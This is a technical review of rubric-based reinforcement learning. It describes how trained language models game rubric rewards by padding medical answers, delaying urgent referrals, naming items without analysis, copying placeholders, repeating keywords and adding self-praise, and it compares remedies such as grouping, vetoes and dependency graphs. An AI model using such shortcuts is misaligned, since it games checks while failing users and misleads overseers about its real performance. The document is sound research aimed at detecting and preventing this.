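The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts and rubrics from *RubricHub*. Each of the 300 training steps used 64 prompts, with eight answers per prompt. ByteDance's Doubao-mini judged the answers during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company, judged them in the tests, so a trained model couldn't raise its test scores just by learning to exploit Doubao-mini's mistakes. The researchers ran each training setup with three random seeds and averaged the results.

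Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are used to judge whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, which were not used in training.

Training on the weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early in training. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter runs and saved the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness on a sample of 300 conversations fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and to 23.8 by the end. Over the same period, the policy's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

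One of the test conversations closely resembles the fever example. The user writes only "My baby has a fever." One consensus criterion requires the answer to convey enough urgency without being alarmist, and not to bury the referral in long or indirect text. The other requires it to either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. The trained policy wrote a 10,890-character answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both criteria as unmet.

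The size of the drop depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where a judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The evidence for a drop is therefore strong, although no physician marked these answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

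The policy may still have been making the important recommendation. In one of the paper's examples, the trained policy does tell the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other material. The weighted sum gives points for the extra material and doesn't penalize its effect on the reader. Delaying the recommendation is slightly different from missing an essential criterion and making up the points elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two failures.

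### What the sum pays for

The researchers also looked for the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need raised the reward by 0.3, because no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9. That is hardly more than noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.1. If the effects add up, a policy could delete its most important advice, name one more concrete item, such as a disease, and still gain about six points.

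The deletion lowers the score so little partly because these rubrics are long. The rubric for one training prompt, from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing the urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, which is one of the higher weights but only 4% of the total. In the fever rubric, which has six criteria, urgent assessment is worth 40% of the total.

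### Testing other explanations

The longer answers might explain the drop in appropriateness. To test this, the researchers halved the maximum length during training, which made the answers 42% shorter on average. Appropriateness was 27.1, compared with 26.0 without the change. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out length completely. But if length were the only problem, appropriateness should have risen by more than 1.1 points.

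They also tried GRPO's KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original version. A weak penalty lowered coverage and left appropriateness about the same. The strongest penalty they tried brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage rose only from the untrained model's 26.6 to 28.4.

Choosing the weights more carefully didn't help either, at least in the one scheme tested. The researchers tripled the weight of every critical criterion, gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero, and added a penalty for needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3.

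The training data don't seem to be the problem. *RubricHub* includes ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate these answers, without reinforcement learning, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score to 35.1, compared with 31.9 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Choosing the best of six answers by rubric score evidently does much less harm than optimizing against those scores for 300 steps. On GPQA-Diamond, however, the larger model's accuracy fell by 12 points after imitation and rose by about 7 after reinforcement learning.

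Two test judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven versions of the smaller model in nearly the same order. But Doubao-mini supplied the training rewards throughout, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a stricter judge during training.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains, with a separate policy for each. They scored all the policies using 200 prompts per domain and the same four general criteria. Under these criteria, an answer should put the user's main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only helpful material without repetition, and separate established claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show how the training reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers.

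| Domain | Appropriateness before training | Change after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine has the largest drop, and empty mentions earn the most reward there. A typical science criterion requires a derivation, such as finding a threshold energy from conservation laws, and merely mentioning a technical term doesn't satisfy it. Of 300 edits that inserted such a term into science answers, 195 left the reward unchanged. Science policies still gained reward by adding correct but unrequested material, and their answers became less focused.

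Whether that is a loss depends on the reader. In rubric-free comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained science policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where its choice was consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given the extra completeness more weight than the extra length. In dialogue, both judges tended to prefer the trained policy, and most of the fall in appropriateness came from the criterion about repetition and unhelpful material.

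The researchers say that the incentives explain most of the pattern across domains, but not the results for writing. Unrequested substance earned nearly as much in writing as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points and both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy. The untrained model was weakest at writing, which left more room for improvement, and the trained policy may work new material into a text where a medical policy would append it. The researchers leave open why writing differs. They also note that the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the effects of the subject and the rubric's shape are hard to separate.

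### Scoring criteria in groups

The most direct way to limit compensation is to make criteria depend on one another. Conjunctive grouping divides the rubric into groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for an unwanted feature means avoiding it. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights without minus signs, the reward is

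$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose the first group in the fever rubric consists of urgent assessment (A), the explanation of why the fever is serious (B) and the avoidance of aspirin (F), worth 10 + 5 + 8 = 23 points. Fluids (C), warning signs (D) and the disclaimer (E) form a second group worth 10. The short answer, which says to take the baby to a doctor and explains why, completes the first group and scores 23/33 = 0.70. The long answer meets every criterion except urgent assessment, so it completes only the second group and scores 10/33 = 0.30. Under the weighted sum, both scored 0.60. Among the four answers from the first section, the long answer's advantage falls from +0.28 to −0.41, so training now makes that answer less likely.

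Grouping also changes what a policy gains by improving on a single criterion. If the policy complies with each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

A criterion adds to the reward only to the extent that the policy is likely to satisfy the rest of its group. This removes most of the reward for an isolated mention, but also removes the reward for partial progress. An answer that says only "take the baby to hospital now" scores 0.40 under the weighted sum but 0 under grouping, because it doesn't explain why.

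The weakness is most obvious when the policy hasn't learned the essential criterion. None of the four answers in the previous section recommended assessment, so none can complete the first group of criteria, and explaining the fever earns nothing. Only the padded answer completes the second group, and its advantage rises from +1.57 under the sum to +1.73 under grouping. The group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing one whole group by completing another.

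*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Every paragraph ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that makes the answer fail the whole group, so extra material can't win back the group's points. The clause can penalise faults that the original criteria didn't cover, such as delaying urgent care or recommending a needless test.

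For the car accident prompt, the 32 criteria became four groups, covering emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). Each group has the combined points of its original criteria, so listing possible causes is worth twice as much as recognising the emergency. An answer fails emergency recognition if, for instance, it presents the situation as non-urgent, but if it meets the other three groups it earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

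Training the smaller model with ProRubric instead of the weighted sum raised its appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage score from 32.1 to 35.0. The larger model scored 45.8 on appropriateness with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. In the fever conversation, the model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,277 characters and met both criteria. ProRubric also produced a higher average over seven benchmarks, by 1.3 points for the smaller model. The weighted sum did better on ResearchQA, which tests how much of a research literature an answer covers, probably because a thorough answer to such questions is a long list.

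Both ProRubric policies remained well below the untrained models in appropriateness. The smaller one's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because the policy could always increase its reward by completing another group. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. Adding a moderate KL penalty to ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 48.0 and a coverage score of 30.5. Coverage was somewhat lower, but this balance is presumably closer to what a developer would want.

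To separate the effect of grouping from that of rewriting, the researchers also kept the original criteria word for word and only told the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. In medicine, this raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. It worked much less well in science, where word-for-word grouping, holistic scoring and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers suggest that assessing a list of demanding derivations together is too much for the judge.

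Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. The test may understate the clauses' effect because it removed only sentences with recognisable failure wording.

### Is strict grouping necessary?

Two variants of ProRubric cast doubt on whether all-or-nothing scoring matters. In one, the judge scored each group of criteria from 0 to 3, and this did about as well as the strict version. The other, which put the whole rubric into a single group, matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, at 33.5. In 63% to 66% of its groups of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from those groups.

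Holistic scoring did just as well without any groups. Gunjal and colleagues write its single score as $r = f_\phi(x, \hat{y}, \{d_j\})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $d_j$ the criteria and $f_\phi$ the judge. No formula combines separate verdicts, so no criterion has a guaranteed effect on the score. Holistic scoring had also done best in their experiments, but they hadn't measured whether it made easy criteria less able to make up for a missed essential one.

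The table compares these rules for the smaller medical model. The last two columns show how each reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Naming an item | Dropping the key advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | +7.3 | −0.9 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
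| ProRubric, graded marks | 36.3 | 35.1 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| Holistic scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

The alternatives all reward naming an item much less, but none lowers the score much for dropping the key advice. With groups in the original wording, the penalty is even slightly smaller than under the sum. This makes sense if the untrained model's answers rarely complete a group, because deleting advice from a group that already fails doesn't lower the score. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from no longer rewarding additions, and less from making the essential criterion essential. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the holistic policy's answers averaged 10,700 characters, only slightly fewer than the sum's 11,700.

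In these experiments, the judge read each group of criteria as a whole and returned one verdict, although the formula for grouping multiplies separate verdicts. In all the successful methods, the judge considers several criteria together before giving credit. The researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is better than graded or holistic scoring. They also found that adding one criterion, which asks for a direct and relevant answer, raised appropriateness under the ordinary sum to 34.2, so the problem may be partly due to what the rubrics left out.

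Holistic scoring needs no hand-tuned weights, but a developer can't tell from the single score which criteria an answer missed. The judge also sets each criterion's weight, which may vary between answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues regard the choice between holistic scoring and hand-tuned weights as a trade-off between performance and control.

A cruder way to stop minor criteria from making up for a missed essential one is to delete them. In one of their HealthBench experiments, Gunjal and colleagues kept only the criteria labelled Essential, and the score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. The policy evidently learned something useful from the minor criteria, though the drop doesn't show that its answers became less appropriate, because HealthBench rewards breadth.

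### Vetoes and caps

A veto removes all credit when an answer violates a particular criterion. *CARE* (2026) uses one against reward hacking. It adds special criteria, which it labels Resist, and multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on them:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{j \in \text{Resist}} c_j$$

A single failed verdict makes the product zero. If urgent assessment were a veto criterion in the fever rubric, the long answer's score would fall from 0.60 to 0, however much advice about fluids it gave. *CARE* cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier method in which a similar veto proved effective.

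Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Half of the reward comes from whether the final answer is correct and half from a weighted sum of rubric criteria. If $R_{\text{ans}}$ and $R_{\text{rub}}$ are these two scores, and $v$ is 0 after a confirmed pitfall and 1 otherwise, the combined reward is

$$R = v\,(0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rub}})$$

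A pitfall here might be misreading a chart value. An answer that makes this mistake loses the credit for its correct observations and even for a correct conclusion. This veto doesn't apply if the judge fails to return a readable verdict.

Training with rubrics averaged 68.0 across four scores for general and academic image questions, compared with 66.3 for training on the final answer alone. But Tian and colleagues never tested the veto separately, and the two runs also differed in batch size. The judge that checked the criteria didn't see the images, so it could catch a misread value only if the criterion stated the correct one.

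A veto is most useful when the fault is serious and easy to recognise, such as recommending aspirin for a baby. However, vetoes make judge errors do more damage. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 5% of checks and its errors are independent, a faultless answer checked against ten veto criteria gets a reward of zero about 40% of the time. If the policy never meets an essential criterion, a veto on that criterion gives every answer a reward of zero. This avoids reinforcing the padded answer, but gives the policy nothing to learn from.

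A saturation rule is less strict. It limits how many points a set of criteria can contribute, so that meeting more of them adds little or nothing. Suppose fluids, warning signs and the disclaimer can earn at most 4 points together, which makes the total 19. The short answer then scores 15/19 = 0.79 and the long one 9/19 = 0.47. An answer with A, B, C and D earns the full reward, and the disclaimer adds nothing. The policy still gets credit for learning A or B separately, which it wouldn't under strict grouping. But someone has to choose the cap, and if it is too low, the policy earns nothing more for listing the warning signs once it has mentioned fluids.

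### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria only make sense if the answer meets another one. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on whether the evidence is true, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Adding up the points without accounting for these dependencies means that an answer can still earn points for using false evidence, even when the judge is right that it uses evidence. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit propagation.

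Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of the dependencies in each rubric before training. Each arrow leads from a parent criterion to a criterion that depends on it. If an answer misses the parent, the dependent criterion keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of its credit. The fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the dependent criterion doesn't apply at all without its parent. If $s_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

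$$\hat{q}_i = s_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \bigl(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

A criterion without parents keeps its original score. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the verdict.

Suppose urgent assessment is a strong prerequisite for fluids, warning signs and the disclaimer. The long answer keeps its 5 points for explaining the fever but only a fifth of its other 10, so it scores 7/25 = 0.28. The table below compares this rule with the others on the four answers from the first section.

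| Answer | Criteria met | Sum | Two groups | Veto on missing A | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A, B, C, D | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Short | A, B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long | B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Bad | C, F | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

All three alternatives rank the short answer above the long one. But strict grouping no longer distinguishes the full answer from the short one, because the full answer lacks the disclaimer and so fails the second group. The veto penalizes the long answer, which is incomplete, as much as the one that recommends aspirin. The dependency graph avoids both problems if its arrows are drawn correctly.

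Lv and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on health conversations, writing and legal reasoning. The smaller model averaged 66.4 with the ordinary sum and 72.6 with GEAR. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. A version with randomly rearranged dependencies scored slightly below the sum on the health test, so the gains required sensible ones.

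Hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all credit from a criterion whose prerequisite fails, scored 64.0 on average, below the sum. Grouping worked in the ProRubric experiments, and one likely reason for the difference is that the judge there considered the whole group before deciding, while a hard gate acts on separate verdicts, so one mistaken verdict can remove correct credit for several other criteria. The tests also measured different things. Lv and colleagues used rubric benchmarks, whose scores are closer to coverage than to appropriateness, so their results don't show whether GEAR would prevent the kind of decline seen in the medical policies.

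Like hard gating, GEAR removes some credit that should count. Lv and colleagues measured how much credit survived when the judge had marked both a criterion and its prerequisite as met. The ordinary sum keeps all of it by definition, while GEAR kept 27% and hard gating kept 19%. On 300 cases with human labels, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%. In those cases, GEAR also reduced the credit that should not have counted from 0.082 to 0.010.

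Another limit is the graph's quality. Human reviewers accepted 92% of the arrows in a sample of 180, but they didn't look for missing ones. GEAR also can't express alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two treatments.

Lv and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, in which they kept the ordinary sum but wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion. In the fever rubric, criterion C would become "mentions fluids, and also says that the baby needs urgent medical assessment". Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3.

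## Checks for exact phrases, length and formatting

Adding a condition to a criterion only helps if the checker can apply it. A program that searches for a fixed phrase can't, but rubric authors still use such programs because they are fast, cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same text. The disclaimer criterion in the fever rubric (E, two points) is a surface-feature check, which tests the form of the text rather than its meaning.

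### What the programs compute

All the texts in the last column of this table would pass.

| Requirement | What the program computes | Worthless text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A title in double angle brackets | Searches for any text between the brackets | `<<title>>` |
| "Fever" and "doctor" at least three times each | Counts each word | "fever doctor fever doctor fever doctor" |
| At least 200 words | Splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces | The letter "p" 200 times |
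| At least three bullets | Counts lines that start with a hyphen or asterisk | Three bullets that each read "item" |
| At least two headings | Counts lines that start with a hash sign | "Introduction" and "Conclusion" with nothing under them |
| A disclaimer at the end | Compares the last sentence with the required one | "Give the baby aspirin. This is not medical advice." |

A response can have the three bullets or closing disclaimer that a rubric requires and still lack the quality the rubric's author had in mind. A more accurate program wouldn't help, because these verdicts are already correct.

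*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog post title wrapped in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model can pass the check by copying the placeholder, without writing a title.

Sometimes the user wants a particular form. Someone who asks for a plain yes or no would reasonably be annoyed by two pages of prose, and a program can check this more reliably than a judge can. In other cases, the form stands in for something harder to measure. A rubric's author may require headings in the hope of getting an organised answer, or a disclaimer in the hope of getting a cautious one. A rough test is whether the user would mind if an otherwise excellent answer lacked the feature; a worried parent, for example, wouldn't miss the disclaimer.

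If the user asked for a specific phrase, length or format, the reward should check for it. The reward also has to cover the task itself, because three empty bullets can meet a formatting requirement without being useful. If a check is only a proxy for quality, a developer can often drop it and ask a judge about quality directly, though judges also make mistakes.

### Good answers that fail

Exact matching also rejects good answers. Suppose an answer to the parent ends with "I can't examine your baby, so please don't rely on this alone." That is a better warning than the fixed phrase, but the program returns 0 and the answer loses two points. A stray capital letter or a pair of asterisks for bold type can have the same effect.

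*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by reporting two scores, though neither accounts for paraphrases. Strict accuracy applies the check to the unedited answer. Loose accuracy also allows for removing the first or last line and some font markers. If a user wants a poem entirely in lowercase and the model opens with "Here is your poem:", the answer fails the strict check but can pass the loose one.

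In training, wrongly failing a good answer also changes what the policy writes. If the answers in a group differ only in how they word the disclaimer, the policy becomes less likely to use the better wording. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, this effect can be as strong as that of the criterion for urgent assessment.

### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Examiners have had similar trouble with computers that mark essays. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* dates the practice to 1966, when a program called Project Essay Grade appeared. One of the best-known later systems is e-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS. The paper's author, Perelman, an MIT critic of automated scoring, writes that its advocates first defended it by pointing to how closely the programs' scores matched those of human graders,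 a defence he considers insufficient.

Such agreement might not last once writers know what the program measures. Good writers often write more and use a wider vocabulary, so a program that measured only length and vocabulary could agree fairly well with human graders on ordinary essays. But writers who knew this could use more words, and more varied ones, without writing well. A high correlation on ordinary essays is therefore weak evidence that the program would accurately score essays written to exploit it.

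*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes an ETS study in which writing specialists tried to mislead the e-rater scoring program. The researchers concluded that e-rater, and perhaps other systems, could fail to evaluate essays accurately if it was the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. A later summary under the same title (2014) reports that, because of this research, newer versions of e-rater flag problematic essays of this kind.

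FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a simpler experiment by a school student on another scoring system developed by ETS. In the opening paragraph of an eight-paragraph essay, he repeated the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked." The system gave the essay a 4, its highest score. This is one anecdote from a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, but an English teacher would be very unlikely to give that opening full marks.

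Exam boards can add a human reader, but this is much harder in model training because there are so many answers to read. Each of the medical training runs in the previous section sampled about 150,000. A student also submits an essay only once, whereas a policy receives a score for every attempt and adjusts to it, which requires no knowledge of how the scorer works.

### Training on instruction checks

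IFEval measures how well models follow instructions that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 200 words". It uses 25 templates, each with a short checking function. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had become good at these templates without becoming much better at following instructions in general. They wrote 58 new templates for another benchmark, IFBench, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

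Models can often already satisfy such checks given enough attempts. *VerIF* (2025) let two models try each IFEval prompt up to 64 times and found success rates over 20% higher than with a single attempt. The checks therefore suit GRPO well, since many groups will contain both passes and failures.

Pyatkin and colleagues used checks of this kind as training rewards. Their reward is a weighted sum of the checks that an answer passes, all of which concern form. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After training, it followed the constraints much better but did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. The last column of the table shows a second run, which added a reward for quality.

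| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on checks | Trained on checks and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The run on checks alone did little damage to knowledge or reasoning. Scores fell from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer to the IFEval and IFBench prompts handled the request, apart from the constraint, and it rated the untrained policy's answers higher.

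Some loss of quality on those prompts is legitimate. If a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, even the best recipe that follows this rule will be awkward. But this can't explain much of the fall on AlpacaEval 2, where most requests don't contain such constraints.

One of the trained model's answers shows how far this can go. The prompt is about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each. Every reduction of one yuan in the price sells another 25 pots, and the user wants to know which reduction gives the highest profit. The answer must also use the word "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, highlight at least six sections and run to at least 972 words. The model wrote the keywords in bold, over and over, and never solved the problem. (The solution is a reduction of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan.)

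The constraints in this prompt are absurd, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can seem unnatural or contrived, but the prompt shows the incentive clearly. If each of the four requirements is worth one point, the repeated keywords earn 4 points, while a correct solution that misses only the length requirement earns 3.

### Adding a check on the task

To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues brought in a reward model. If $V$ is the reward from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

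$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. Assuming the repeated keywords score below it and a correct solution scores above it, the keywords now earn 3.5 points and the correct solution that is too short earns 4. But a correct solution that misses two of the four requirements earns only 3, which is still less than the keywords earn. A good answer that passes no checks earns no points.

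As the last column of the table shows, this restored most of the lost helpfulness but cut the improvement on IFBench from 19.1 points to 4.5. The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, because the one with the reward model sampled eight answers per prompt instead of the usual sixteen. Still, the combined reward looks more like a compromise between helpfulness and instruction following than a way to achieve both.

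IFDecorator, a method by Guo and colleagues, uses programs to check the format and a judge to check requirements such as style. The judge also checks whether the answer does what the user wanted, a step called IntentCheck. An answer earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. This is conjunctive grouping with a single group, so passing the format checks can't make up for ignoring the request.

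Under such a strict rule, every answer to a hard prompt may fail. Guo and colleagues therefore generated instructions of varying difficulty and trained on the 3,625 that a model passed only some of the time. Their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 83.7 on IFEval, compared with 79.1 without this filter and 79.5 when the judge used a single question instead of a checklist of specific ones. In medicine, however, holistic scoring had done at least as well as separate criteria, perhaps because the important requirements there are harder to judge one at a time.

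To measure reward hacking, the researchers wrote trap prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a character to reach a required length. Their hack rate is the share of trap prompts where the answer uses at least one of these shortcuts. The traps aren't part of the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid them.

IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the researchers trained with format programs alone, the rate peaked at 65.74% during training, though a peak isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking, but IntentCheck reduced it substantially even with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge.

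A policy trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best model trained with the full method scored 87.4%. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen the policy that cheats more. The full method improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score on FollowBench, which includes constraints that programs can't check, from 52.0 to 56.1, and left its average over 12 general tests almost unchanged. The 7.60% hack rate is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary use, because trap prompts are designed to invite cheating. The patterns also cover only shortcuts that the researchers already knew.

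Models learned much less in these experiments when trained on a fixed set of good and bad answers, though this might seem safer because the policy can't keep discovering new ways to pass. When Guo and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, the method used for the checklists in the first section, the IFEval score fell slightly from 72.6 to 71.5. In a similar comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 scored 79.7 with this method and 89.7 with GRPO.

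### What happens when a surface feature earns a bonus

In most training runs, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from better answers and how much from a feature the judge happens to like. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a known bonus to the reward themselves. Their setup is called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second judge checks only whether the answer has a particular feature. The reward is

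$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers intended the bonus to imitate a hidden bias in the judge, but it has the same effect as an extra criterion on form. It is a large one. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature beats an answer with a clean score of 0.8 and no feature.

They tested bonuses for four features. The lexical bonus rewarded certain words or phrases, such as "empower" in one run and closing phrases containing "feel free" in another. The format bonus rewarded a fixed three-part structure, and the tone bonus rewarded warm or reassuring closings. The self-praise bonus rewarded self-praise, such as a postscript saying the response fully meets the user's needs. Tone and self-praise are partly matters of content, but a policy can add a reassuring or self-praising sentence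 without improving the rest of the answer.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the policy and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters as both judges. They trained the policy with each bonus on two sets of prompts, the VerInstruct instructions from *VerIF* and the health conversations from HealthBench, for eight runs in total. They tracked the clean score separately and never used it alone as the reward in these runs.

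They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two conditions held. The average bonus had to reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, which means roughly 16% to 24% of answers earned it. The feature also had to appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers, set between 15% and 30%. They tried twelve combinations of these thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

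| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Tone | – | No hacking |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Format | – | No hacking |

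In the six runs with hacking, the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The step where hacking began is fairly exact for most of these runs, but the format run on instructions changed gradually, and the twelve combinations gave starting points between steps 301 and 443.

### Why some features come first

Wang and colleagues explain the order with the odds ratio, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers. If $p$ is its frequency among successful answers and $q$ its frequency among the others, then

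$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio would be 0.58, close to the values measured for self-praise. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers.

When the ratio is low, the clean score counteracts the bonus. Answers with self-praise earn the extra 0.5 but tend to lose points elsewhere, so their average advantage is smaller. When the ratio is 1 or higher, the clean score doesn't counteract the bonus, and the feature may spread partly because good answers already contain it. A criterion's effective weight depends on its covariance with the total for the same reason.

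In both sets of prompts, runs with a higher odds ratio started hacking earlier. With three runs in each set, the chance of both orders matching by luck is 1 in 36. But the ratio doesn't predict the step at which hacking starts. The word bonus had a higher ratio on instructions than on health conversations (1.09 versus 0.91), yet hacking started later (step 116 versus 91). The features may also have differed in how common they were at the start, which alone would affect how soon GRPO could reinforce them. Six runs are too few to separate these explanations.

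The researchers also use rarity to explain the two runs without hacking. A warm closing is unusual in an answer to a technical instruction, as is a rigid three-part structure in a reply to a health question. Most groups may therefore contain no example to reinforce, as with urgent assessment in the fever example. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training would lead to hacking in these runs too, but they didn't test this.

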